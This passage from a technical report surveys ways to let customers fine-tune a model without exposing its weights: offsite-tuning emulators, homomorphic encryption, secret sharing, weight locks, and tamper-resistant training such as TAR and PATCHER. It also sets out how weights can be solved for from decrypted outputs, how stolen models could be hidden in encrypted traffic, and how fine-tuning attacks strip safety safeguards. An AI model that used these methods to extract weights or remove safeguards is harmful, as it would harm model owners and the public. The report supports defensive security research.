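A developer that doesn't trust hardware to protect its weights has two other ways to let a customer tune the model. In offsite-tuning, the customer trains against a weakened imitation of the model and never receives the whole original. In encrypted training, the parties run the real model on disguised numbers that the computer doing the arithmetic can't read. Researchers have made both work, but only on models much smaller than the ones developers most want to protect.

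### Training against an emulator

Xiao, Lin and Han (2023), in *Offsite-Tuning*, proposed the first method for cases like the hospital's, where the customer can't send out its data and the owner can't send out its model. They split the model M into two parts:

M = [A, E]

A is the few layers nearest the input and the output, which the customer will train. Xiao and colleagues call these layers the adapter, but they are original layers of the model, unlike the added weights of a LoRA adapter. E is the middle of the model, which stays frozen. The method has four steps:

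1. The owner compresses E into a smaller emulator, E*.
2. The owner sends A and E* to the customer.
3. The customer trains A on its own data, using E* in place of the missing middle. The result is A′.
4. The customer returns A′, and the owner plugs it into the full model to get M′ = [A′, E].

To train the layers nearest the input, the customer needs gradients that have passed back through the middle of the model. The emulator supplies approximate gradients, which are good enough if they update those layers in roughly the same direction as gradients from the real middle would.

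Xiao and colleagues set three conditions for success. The plugged-in model M′ must beat the untuned original. It must also beat the tuned emulator [A′, E*], because otherwise the customer could use the emulator instead of the owner's model. Finally, it should come close to a model fine-tuned with full access to the weights.

The simplest way to build an emulator is to drop layers at regular intervals. In GPT2-XL, for example, which has 48 layers, the researchers assigned two layers at each end to A and cut the 44 in between to 16. They then used distillation, training those 16 on public text to imitate the output of the original 44. They also tried deleting individual weights and storing weights in fewer bits, but those emulators performed almost as well as the plugged-in model, so they protected the owner poorly.

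The table shows average accuracy on eight question-answering tests, on subjects such as school science and common sense. The researchers lacked the computing power to fully fine-tune the two larger models or to distil emulators for them, so those models' emulators consist of the layers left after others were dropped.

| Model | Layers the customer receives | Untuned original | Tuned emulator | Plugged-in model | Full fine-tuning |
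|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 20 of 48 | 41.9% | 45.4% | 48.3% | 49.9% |
| OPT-1.3B | 12 of 24 | 42.5% | 46.6% | 49.0% | 49.9% |
| OPT-6.7B | 22 of 32 | 48.4% | 35.6% | 53.0% | – |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 16 of 30 | 46.0% | 42.0% | 52.1% | – |

On average, the method met every condition the researchers could test. But with the two smaller models, the tuned emulator also beat the untuned original, so a customer who kept it would have a better model for its task than the owner's standard product.

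Some individual results were also weaker than the averages. On WebQuestions, a test of factual knowledge, the plugged-in GPT2-XL scored 19.9%, barely ahead of the tuned emulator's 18.9% and well short of the 26.4% from full fine-tuning. With image models, the emulator did almost as well as the plugged-in model. On a test of recognising pet breeds, the emulator of a model called EVA scored 96.2% and the plugged-in model 96.5%, so a customer with an easy task has little reason to send its trained layers back.

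Offsite-tuning saves the customer computing power. Combined with LoRA, it trained OPT-1.3B about 6.5 times as fast as full fine-tuning, because the customer's machine holds fewer layers and updates fewer weights. But the customer can't test the plugged-in model during training, so it has to return the version that works best with the emulator, which may not be the best one for the full model.

### Better emulators reveal more of the model

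The distillation results show a conflict for the owner, because an emulator that is better for training is also more worth keeping for the customer. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between (lower is better), on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Distilling the GPT2-XL emulator improved the plugged-in model from 19.7 to 14.9, but it improved the tuned emulator from 30.5 to 17.6, which removed most of the plugged-in model's advantage over the customer's copy.

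In *ScaleOT*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the plugged-in model more than the emulator. To find which layers matter most, they repeatedly replaced half of them with small networks called harmonizers and recorded which combinations predicted text best. During this process, the harmonizers also learned to stand in for the missing layers. In the final emulator, harmonizers replace the least important quarter of the layers, and the customer trains the most important ones.

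They then weakened the emulator on purpose. In each remaining middle layer, they replaced the attention weights, which combine information from different tokens, with low-rank approximations, similar in form to LoRA's update. This rank compression hurt the emulator more than the plugged-in model, as the average scores for GPT2-XL on the same eight tests show:

| Method | Tuned emulator | Plugged-in model | Gap |
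|---|---|---|---|
| Original offsite-tuning | 45.4% | 48.3% | 2.9 points |
| ScaleOT without rank compression | 48.5% | 50.1% | 1.6 points |
| ScaleOT with rank compression | 45.0% | 49.3% | 4.3 points |

Without rank compression, ScaleOT's plugged-in model slightly beat full fine-tuning (49.9%), but the customer's emulator was almost as good as the plugged-in model. Rank compression lowered the plugged-in model's score by 0.8 points and widened its lead over the emulator to 4.3 points. The method also worked on LLaMA-7B, where the plugged-in model scored 58.2% and the tuned emulator scored 49.8%, the same as the untuned original.

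A year later, much the same team wrote the conflict as a formula. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, choose the compressed weights ŵ to minimise

|∇ℓ(ŵ) − ∇ℓ(w)| − λ(ℓ(ŵ) − ℓ(w))

where w is the original weights, ℓ is the loss and ∇ℓ is its gradient. The first part is small when the customer's layers get nearly the same gradients as they would from the real model. The second part rewards an emulator that predicts badly, and the owner sets λ according to how much it values secrecy. The formula works because a model can make much worse predictions while its gradients still point in useful directions. GradOT uses it to decide which parts of each layer to remove, with no need to train the emulator.

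All of this work measures secrecy by how badly the emulator performs as delivered. This is a weak test because it doesn't measure what a determined customer could rebuild from the emulator. The OPT-6.7B customer receives 22 of the model's 32 layers with their original weights. With ScaleOT, the GPT2-XL customer receives a model with 1.05 billion weights, about 64% of the original's 1.64 billion.

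A customer trying to steal the model could presumably train its own harmonizers, like those in ScaleOT, to replace the missing layers. ScaleOT's harmonizers make up only 1% to 2% of the weights and learn from ordinary public text while the original layers stay frozen. Brown and colleagues' success in repairing heavily compressed models also suggests that a weak emulator could be improved. Xiao and colleagues left open whether someone could reconstruct the full model from the parts the customer receives.

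Later researchers have been sceptical of offsite-tuning. *PrivTune* (2025) warns that the emulator puts the owner's model at risk because its structure is similar to the original's. *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) treats offsite-tuning as a trade in which the owner gives up some of the model's secrecy so that the customer can keep its data in-house. *FedProxy* (2026) found that offsite-tuning methods consistently performed worse than ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that ScaleOT's nearly lossless results may not generalise.

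The customer's data isn't completely safe either. The hospital keeps its notes but returns layers trained on them, and the owner could try to extract passages from those layers. Doctors would also have to send new notes to the owner's servers to use the finished model.

Offsite-tuning therefore suits an owner that can accept exposing part of its model. The owner can't take an emulator back after sending it, and sending real layers of its most valuable model to a competitor would be unwise.

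### One layer under homomorphic encryption

Encrypted training uses the real model, so it has different difficulties. Suppose one layer of the owner's model computes y = Wx, where the rows of W are (2, 1) and (1, 3), and the customer's input is x = (3, 1). Without encryption, the layer outputs y = (2×3 + 1×1, 1×3 + 3×1) = (7, 6).

With homomorphic encryption, the owner can calculate this answer without seeing x. The customer chooses a secret key, say 7. To encrypt a number m, it picks a random number a and a small error e, and sends the pair (a, b), where b = 7a + 100m + e:

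- For m = 3, with a = 12 and e = 1, the pair is (12, 385).
- For m = 1, with a = 5 and e = −1, the pair is (5, 134).

The owner multiplies these pairs by its weights as if they were ordinary numbers. For the first row of W, it computes 2 × (12, 385) + 1 × (5, 134) = (29, 904) and sends the result back. The customer subtracts 7 × 29 from 904 to get 701, then divides by 100 and rounds to get 7, the correct answer. The second row gives (27, 787), which decrypts to 598, or 6 after dividing and rounding.

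Anyone could break encryption that uses numbers this small. Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) use the same structure in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, but they encrypt 2,048 numbers together and use arithmetic that wraps around at a very large value.

The errors are necessary for security, but they grow with every operation. In the example, the second answer was already off by 2, and after enough multiplications the rounding would give a wrong result. A system that computes many layers in a row has to refresh its encrypted numbers regularly, a slow step called bootstrapping. The scheme also handles only addition and multiplication directly, so the other functions in a language model need approximations.

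### The same layer with secret sharing

Secure multi-party computation hides numbers by splitting them between two parties. In a system that counts from 0 to 99 and then starts again, the customer could split 3 into 58 and 45, because 58 + 45 = 103, which wraps around to 3. The customer keeps one share and gives the other to the model's owner. Each share alone is a random number that reveals nothing about the original.

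Addition is easy because each party adds its own shares. Multiplying by a public weight is just as easy. But if the weight w is also secret and the parties have split it too, they need some help to multiply it by x. Before training starts, a third party gives them shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c = ab. The parties then reveal x − a and w − b, which look random to both of them, and use the identity

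wx = c + (x − a)b + (w − b)a + (x − a)(w − b)

If x = 3, w = 2, a = 5 and b = 9, the right-hand side is 45 − 18 − 35 + 14 = 6, which equals xw. Each party can compute its share of the answer from what it holds, without learning x or w from the other.

The arithmetic takes much less computation than in homomorphic encryption, but the parties have to exchange messages whenever they multiply two secrets. They can send many messages at once, but a language model needs an enormous number of them. Functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, require long sequences of multiplications and comparisons.

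### How a customer can solve for the weights

The customer in the homomorphic example knows its input, (3, 1), and has decrypted the layer's output, (7, 6). Suppose its next input is (1, 2) and the output is (4, 7). If the first row of W is (p, q), the customer has two equations:

3p + q = 7
p + 2q = 4

The only solution is p = 2 and q = 1. The second outputs give 3r + t = 6 and r + 2t = 7 for the other row, so r = 1 and t = 3. The customer now has all of W, even though the encryption worked as intended and the owner never sent any weights.

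Larger layers only require more equations. Frery and colleagues tuned Llama-3.2-1B, whose layers are 2,048 wide. At 16 tokens per training step, a customer could collect enough inputs in 128 steps. The decrypted answers contain small errors, so the customer might need to repeat some inputs and average the results.

A customer could also choose inputs that reveal W. If it encrypts a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, the reply is one column of W. The owner couldn't notice, because the encryption that protects patient notes would also hide these inputs. Frery and colleagues avoid the problem by using a model whose weights are already public. Their system was designed to protect the customer's data, not the model.

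Revealing even a few intermediate results can let a customer copy the secret part of a model. In *VeilTune*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined three systems designed to train an owner's model on a customer's data without showing the customer the model. In their tests, the secret was a LoRA adapter on a public base model. When a system revealed the adapted layers' outputs, the customer could copy the adapter from one batch of 32 examples. The copy gave the same answer as the original on 99.2% of test sentences from SST-2, a set of positive and negative film reviews.

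A model that the customer trained alone already agreed with the owner's on 90.6% of the reviews, so that figure overstates the attack's effect. The attack made more difference on RTE, a harder test of whether one sentence follows from another, where it raised agreement from 72.4% to 93.0%. When the other two systems revealed only the model's final scores, a customer who slipped 512 public sentences into each batch still reached 83% to 88% agreement on RTE.

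An adapter contains far less secret information than a complete model, so one batch probably isn't enough to copy a large base model. But protecting the weights properly requires hiding every intermediate value, and even then attackers could use the final answers for extraction attacks like the one by Carlini and colleagues.

### Language models tuned under encryption

Four recent systems hide the customer's training data from the model's owner, but they differ in how well they protect the base model.

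| System | Model | Time | Traffic | Base weights hidden from the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frery and colleagues, homomorphic | Llama-3.2-1B | 58 minutes for one step of 16 tokens | About 0.4 MB for each use of a layer | No, they are public |
| FELID, homomorphic | BERT-style, 2 layers | 11 minutes for one batch of 16 texts | No exchange during training | Not a stated aim, but the customer sees only final predictions |
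| SecP-Tuning, multi-party | RoBERTa-large, 24 layers | 8.8 hours for a full run | 14.2 TB | Yes, apart from what the final scores reveal |
| VeilTune, multi-party | RoBERTa-large, 24 layers | 2.5 hours for a full run | 3.9 TB per party | No, they are public; only the adapter is secret |

Frery and colleagues, who work at the encryption company Zama, have the server do only the multiplications by base weights. The customer's computer does everything else, including all work on the LoRA adapter. On a laptop GPU, training took 216 seconds per token. If the hospital's 20,000 notes had 400 tokens each, one pass through them would take that GPU about 55 years. Many servers could share the work, but the hospital's model has 70 times as many weights as the one they trained.

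The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but limited. Homomorphic encryption works with whole numbers, so the researchers had to round the model's values to eight bits. In an unencrypted test of 2,500 steps, the rounded model's perplexity was 1.239, compared with 1.238 for the normal version. They compared the encrypted and unencrypted versions for only five steps, and the losses were almost identical.

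*FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the whole computation encrypted on the server. The customer can upload its data and go offline, and it never sees the output of an individual layer, so it can't solve for the weights one matrix at a time. FELID replaces softmax with a function that is easier to compute under encryption and combines other functions with the bootstrapping step. A batch took 651 seconds on one H200 data-centre GPU, compared with 5,238 seconds for the previous best method on the same hardware.

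With one version of the replacement function, encryption lowered the average score on three language tests only slightly, from 0.750 to 0.746. But training is slow, even though the model has only two layers. The measured time covers a single batch, and five passes through 2,500 examples would take about six days.

*SecP-Tuning* (2025) comes closest to what an owner of secret weights needs, because it splits both the weights and the customer's data into shares. It avoids the backward pass, which is especially resource-intensive in this setting. Instead, the customer tries different prompts, which are lists of numbers placed before the text, and a search program on the customer's own computer uses their scores to pick better ones. The weights never change, so this method can't teach the model as much as ordinary fine-tuning. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, it averaged 76.9% on four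 tasks, while VeilTune averaged 82.2%.

VeilTune runs the complete training step on shares, including the backward pass and the update. On the film reviews, it reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the same training without protection. But it trained on only 32 short examples, over 150 steps. The run took 2.5 hours on a fast local network and almost 28 hours over a slower connection like one between distant sites.

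VeilTune also has to discard some training steps. Rounding occasionally fails and produces a huge wrong number, so the system checks for such numbers and skips the affected step without telling either party. It skipped about 10% of steps on the film reviews and half on Yelp reviews, which are longer. Without this check, accuracy on RTE fell from 65.7% to 52.7%, close to the accuracy of guessing.

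VeilTune would require more time and communication if the base model were secret. Its parties can multiply by public weights without exchanging messages, but they would need to communicate for every multiplication by a secret weight. Xie and colleagues cite figures of 65.9 hours and 67.4 terabytes for full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large with secret weights on the same film reviews.

### Whether encrypted training is ready

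In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that homomorphic encryption was not ready for large models, and the 2026 results don't overturn that judgement. FELID is eight times as fast as its predecessor but still takes 11 minutes to train a two-layer model on 16 texts. Multi-party computation can handle a larger model, RoBERTa-large, but that model dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. TEEs slow training far less and, despite the attacks on them, remain the only practical way to hide a large model from the host during training.

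Encryption could become useful sooner for small, specialised models, such as one that sorts a bank's complaints. An owner should check what each system assumes about the other party. SecP-Tuning and VeilTune both assume that everyone follows the protocol, even if they try to learn secrets from the messages they receive. A customer willing to open a server and attach an interposer to its memory would probably also send false messages. Protection against cheating exists, but it adds considerably more overhead. VeilTune also needs an outside party that supplies the random numbers and doesn't collude with either side.

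Encryption can weaken other controls, such as limits on outgoing data. In a VeilTune run, each party exchanges 3.9 terabytes of random-looking numbers in 2.5 hours. An intruder on the owner's side could hide a stolen model in that traffic, and inspecting the messages wouldn't reveal it.

The owner also can't check encrypted training data for harmful examples. With VeilTune, it at least receives the finished adapter and can test it before anyone uses it. With FELID, the adapter, prompts and answers all stay encrypted under the customer's key, so the owner would be running a model it could neither test nor monitor.

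## Models that resist use or tuning without permission

The methods so far all try to keep unauthorized people from getting readable weights. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) points out that moderation, monitoring and access controls no longer apply once the weights are open. The owner can then rely only on protection built into the weights. Researchers have tried removing a small, essential part of the model to serve as a key, and training the model so that harmful fine-tuning has little effect.

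### A lock made from the model's own weights

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a locking method called AdaLoc. Its key consists of the model's most influential weights, so it is part of the model itself, unlike the key that decrypts a stored model.

To find those weights, the owner adds up the absolute values of the weights in each neuron (or each filter, for many image models). A neuron with weights 0.9, −0.7 and 0.4 scores 2.0, while one with 0.1, 0 and −0.2 scores 0.3. The owner picks the top-scoring 5% in each layer, saves the positions and values of their weights as the key, and sets those weights to zero in the model. Writing the saved values back restores the original model exactly.

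Large weights suit this purpose because the model fails without them and because they change most during fine-tuning. Training them alone can therefore teach the model a new task. Wang and colleagues tested this with ResNet-152, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories. Training only the key reached 88.9% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for full fine-tuning and 28.6% for training a random 5% of neurons. The method worked less well on language models. For example, DeBERTa scored 66.2% on a test of sentiment in tweets with key-only training and 74.5% with full fine-tuning.

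To make an authorised update, the owner puts the key weights back, trains only those weights and removes them again. Because the rest of the model never changes, copies already in circulation stay locked, and authorised users need only the new key. Older locking methods let fine-tuning change the other weights too, which largely undid the lock.

The table shows ResNet-152's accuracy after Wang and colleagues adapted it from recognising handwritten digits to three other tasks. Random guessing would score 10% on the first two and 1% on CIFAR-100.

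| Task | AdaLoc with the key | AdaLoc without the key | Best older method without its key | AdaLoc after an attacker's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.6% | 10.0% | 81.7% | 28.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 91.3% | 10.0% | 80.1% | 26.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.9% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 6.1% |

### How strong the lock is

The attackers in the last column had the locked weights, the architecture and up to 20% of the training data, and tried to repair the model by fine-tuning it. Wang and colleagues did not test attackers who prune the model, add adapters or distil it, and relied instead on an analysis of an earlier lock. They also assumed that the owner stores the key safely, and did not analyse attackers who exploit the rule for choosing the key.

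The fine-tuning attack seems to have been weak. A fifth of Fashion-MNIST is 12,000 images, and a simple classifier trained from scratch on that many usually gets around 80% right. An attacker would therefore have done much better than 28.3% without using the stolen model at all. The older methods' results also suggest that ordinary fine-tuning can repair a locked model. AdaLoc avoids this during authorised updates because the owner freezes the other weights, but a thief has no reason to freeze them.

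Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a supercomputer might need millions of years to crack a network with many layers. But a thief doesn't need the original values, because any values that make the model work are enough. The zeros also show which weights are missing.

The experiments covered only classifiers, so it is unclear whether the lock would work on a model that writes text. For the hospital's model with 70 billion weights, the key would take up about 7 gigabytes, and a thief could read the other 133 gigabytes. Encrypting the whole file would protect it better in storage. AdaLoc makes more sense where a TEE is too small to hold a complete model, as with ARM's TrustZone, which typically offers about 10 megabytes of protected memory.

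The lock also doesn't protect the weights from a customer who is allowed to tune them. Training the key requires both the key and the locked model, which together make up the complete model. An owner who wants to keep the weights from that customer still has to run the training on its own machines or in a TEE.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) introduces the other approach under the name "self-destructing models". The developer searches for weights that let the model do its normal work but make it a poor starting point for learning a harmful task. Despite the name, nothing in the model destroys itself. Researchers first tried this approach on a small BERT-style language model.

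Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adapted the idea to larger language models. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as training that suppresses its knowledge of biological weapons. It then runs two nested loops. In the inner loop, the training program makes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it as an attacker would, for 64 steps. In the outer loop, it adjusts the original so that such attacks fail, and repeats the whole process 750 times. The program looks for the weights θ that minimise

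λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

- **attack(θ)** is the set of weights that results when a simulated attacker fine-tunes the model.
- **L_TR** is the tamper-resistance loss, which the program measures on the attacked copy. It is low when the attack has failed.
- **E** is the average over different simulated attacks, so that the model doesn't learn to resist only one of them.
- **L_retain** measures damage to normal performance. It rises if the model predicts harmless text less well, or if its activations on that text move away from those of the model before this training.
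- **λ₁ and λ₂** set the balance between resistance and normal performance. For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 and 1.

Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect the result of a 64-step attack takes a lot of computation, so TAR approximates it. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 and the attack moves it to 0.62. TAR calculates the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss at 0.62, then applies it to the original weight at 0.50. This treats the attack as adding a fixed 0.12 to the weight, which is only approximately true.

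The defense depends heavily on the choice of L_TR. Earlier work made the attacker's own training loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss rose sharply during the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker soon recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token, which eventually thwarted the simulated attacker at every step.

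In its developers' tests, TAR worked well at restricting dangerous knowledge. On multiple-choice biosecurity questions, where guessing scores 25%, the undefended Llama-3-8B model scored 70.5%. After 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, models with other defences averaged between 61% and 66%, while the TAR model averaged 35.2%. But TAR lowered accuracy on harmless subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a commercial model. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals. Attacked TAR models still complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the standard model.

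### Tests by other researchers

Qi and colleagues retested TAR and an older defence, RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful material into noise. They tested the defences' published models and used only the kinds of attack that each was supposed to withstand. Small changes to the training set-up or the test prompts greatly weakened both defences. In one test of RepNoise, they changed only the order of the training examples, which the original code had kept fixed.

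According to Qi and colleagues, Tamirisa and colleagues had claimed that their defence, TAR, could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps. Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may still make attacks harder, but want developers to state the defences' limits, as makers of safes do. One standard rating, for example, certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

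A larger test gave similar results. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 models in nine ways and searched for the most effective settings for each pairing of model and attack. They counted only attacks that left the model with at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a broken model is of little use to an attacker. They scored the models' responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly the responses complied. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

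The published TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. However, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models, but none of the defences withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. They cite a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while the best defence in outside tests lasted several hundred.

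### The strongest results of 2025 and 2026

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a defence in which the developer removes text on dangerous subjects from the pre-training data, so the model never learns the material. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which takes more work than removing a refusal. The researchers tested this defence with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, far more than the few hundred that TAR is now said to withstand.

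That is a real improvement, but the forum post *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that those 10,000 steps cost only about $200. It also notes a lack of rigorous studies on how resistance changes with model size, so the result may not carry over to a model many times larger. An owner would have to repeat the pre-training to add this defence to a finished model.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which works on models that have already been pre-trained. TAR simulates new attacks for every update to the model, so long attacks quickly become too expensive. PATCHER simulates one attack of 300 steps, records the total change δ that it made to the weights, and reuses δ for the next 1,000 updates. It minimises

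α · L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L_safe(θ)

where L_safe is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests. The first term trains the model to answer safely after the attack, and the second keeps it safe without one. The researchers set α to 0.5, which gives the two equal weight.

They then attacked a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights for 2,000 steps, using 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 maths problems. Afterwards, the PATCHER model gave harmful answers to 18.2% of requests in one standard test, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training and 91.2% for a TAR model.

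PATCHER was much less effective when the attack used an unfamiliar dataset. On the hardest one, it reduced the share of harmful answers in the same test only from 76.1% to 71.4%. Its protection also weakened as the attacker used more examples. These results come from PATCHER's own developers, and TAR's history is a good reason to wait for outside tests before relying on the results.

Someone with a model's weights may not need to fine-tune them to get around its safeguards. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that manipulating the model's prompts or internal representations can do this with far fewer resources.

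### Harmful tuning, all tuning and tuning without a key

Most of these methods address a different problem from the one an owner of secret weights faces. An owner might want to block harmful tuning, all tuning, or tuning by anyone without a key, and a method that does one of these may not help with the others.

**Blocking harmful tuning.** TAR and PATCHER both aim to prevent fine-tuning for harmful purposes. Neither is meant to stop a competitor from tuning a stolen model to draft contracts, because that task is harmless. PATCHER even counts it as a success that its model still learns maths from fine-tuning. The competitor could also use the stolen model without tuning it, since both methods deliberately preserve its normal performance. They reduce the harm a stolen model can do to the public, but do little to protect its commercial value.

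**Blocking all tuning** would make a stolen model less useful to a competitor. The owner could keep an ordinary version for its own training and hand out only resistant copies. But the simulated attacks in TAR's formula would then have to cover every task a competitor might choose, from contracts to customer support. PATCHER's weakness on unfamiliar data suggests this would be very difficult. A model worth stealing also already has most of the skills a new task needs.

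Blocking tuning by anyone who lacks a key comes closest to what the owner wants, because authorised customers could still adapt the model. AdaLoc is designed to do this, but the evidence for it comes from small classifiers and a weak attack. No method described here has been shown to keep a thief from tuning a large language model while letting a keyholder do so.

Training a model to resist harmful tuning may be more useful in a hosted service than when customers hold the weights, because the host can limit the number of training steps and filter out most harmful examples. Hossain and colleagues tested an attack under similar limits, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. After they adjusted a defence called Booster to resist this attack, the harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. A host would have to test the defence on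 its own model, and could then use it alongside its other checks on customers' jobs.
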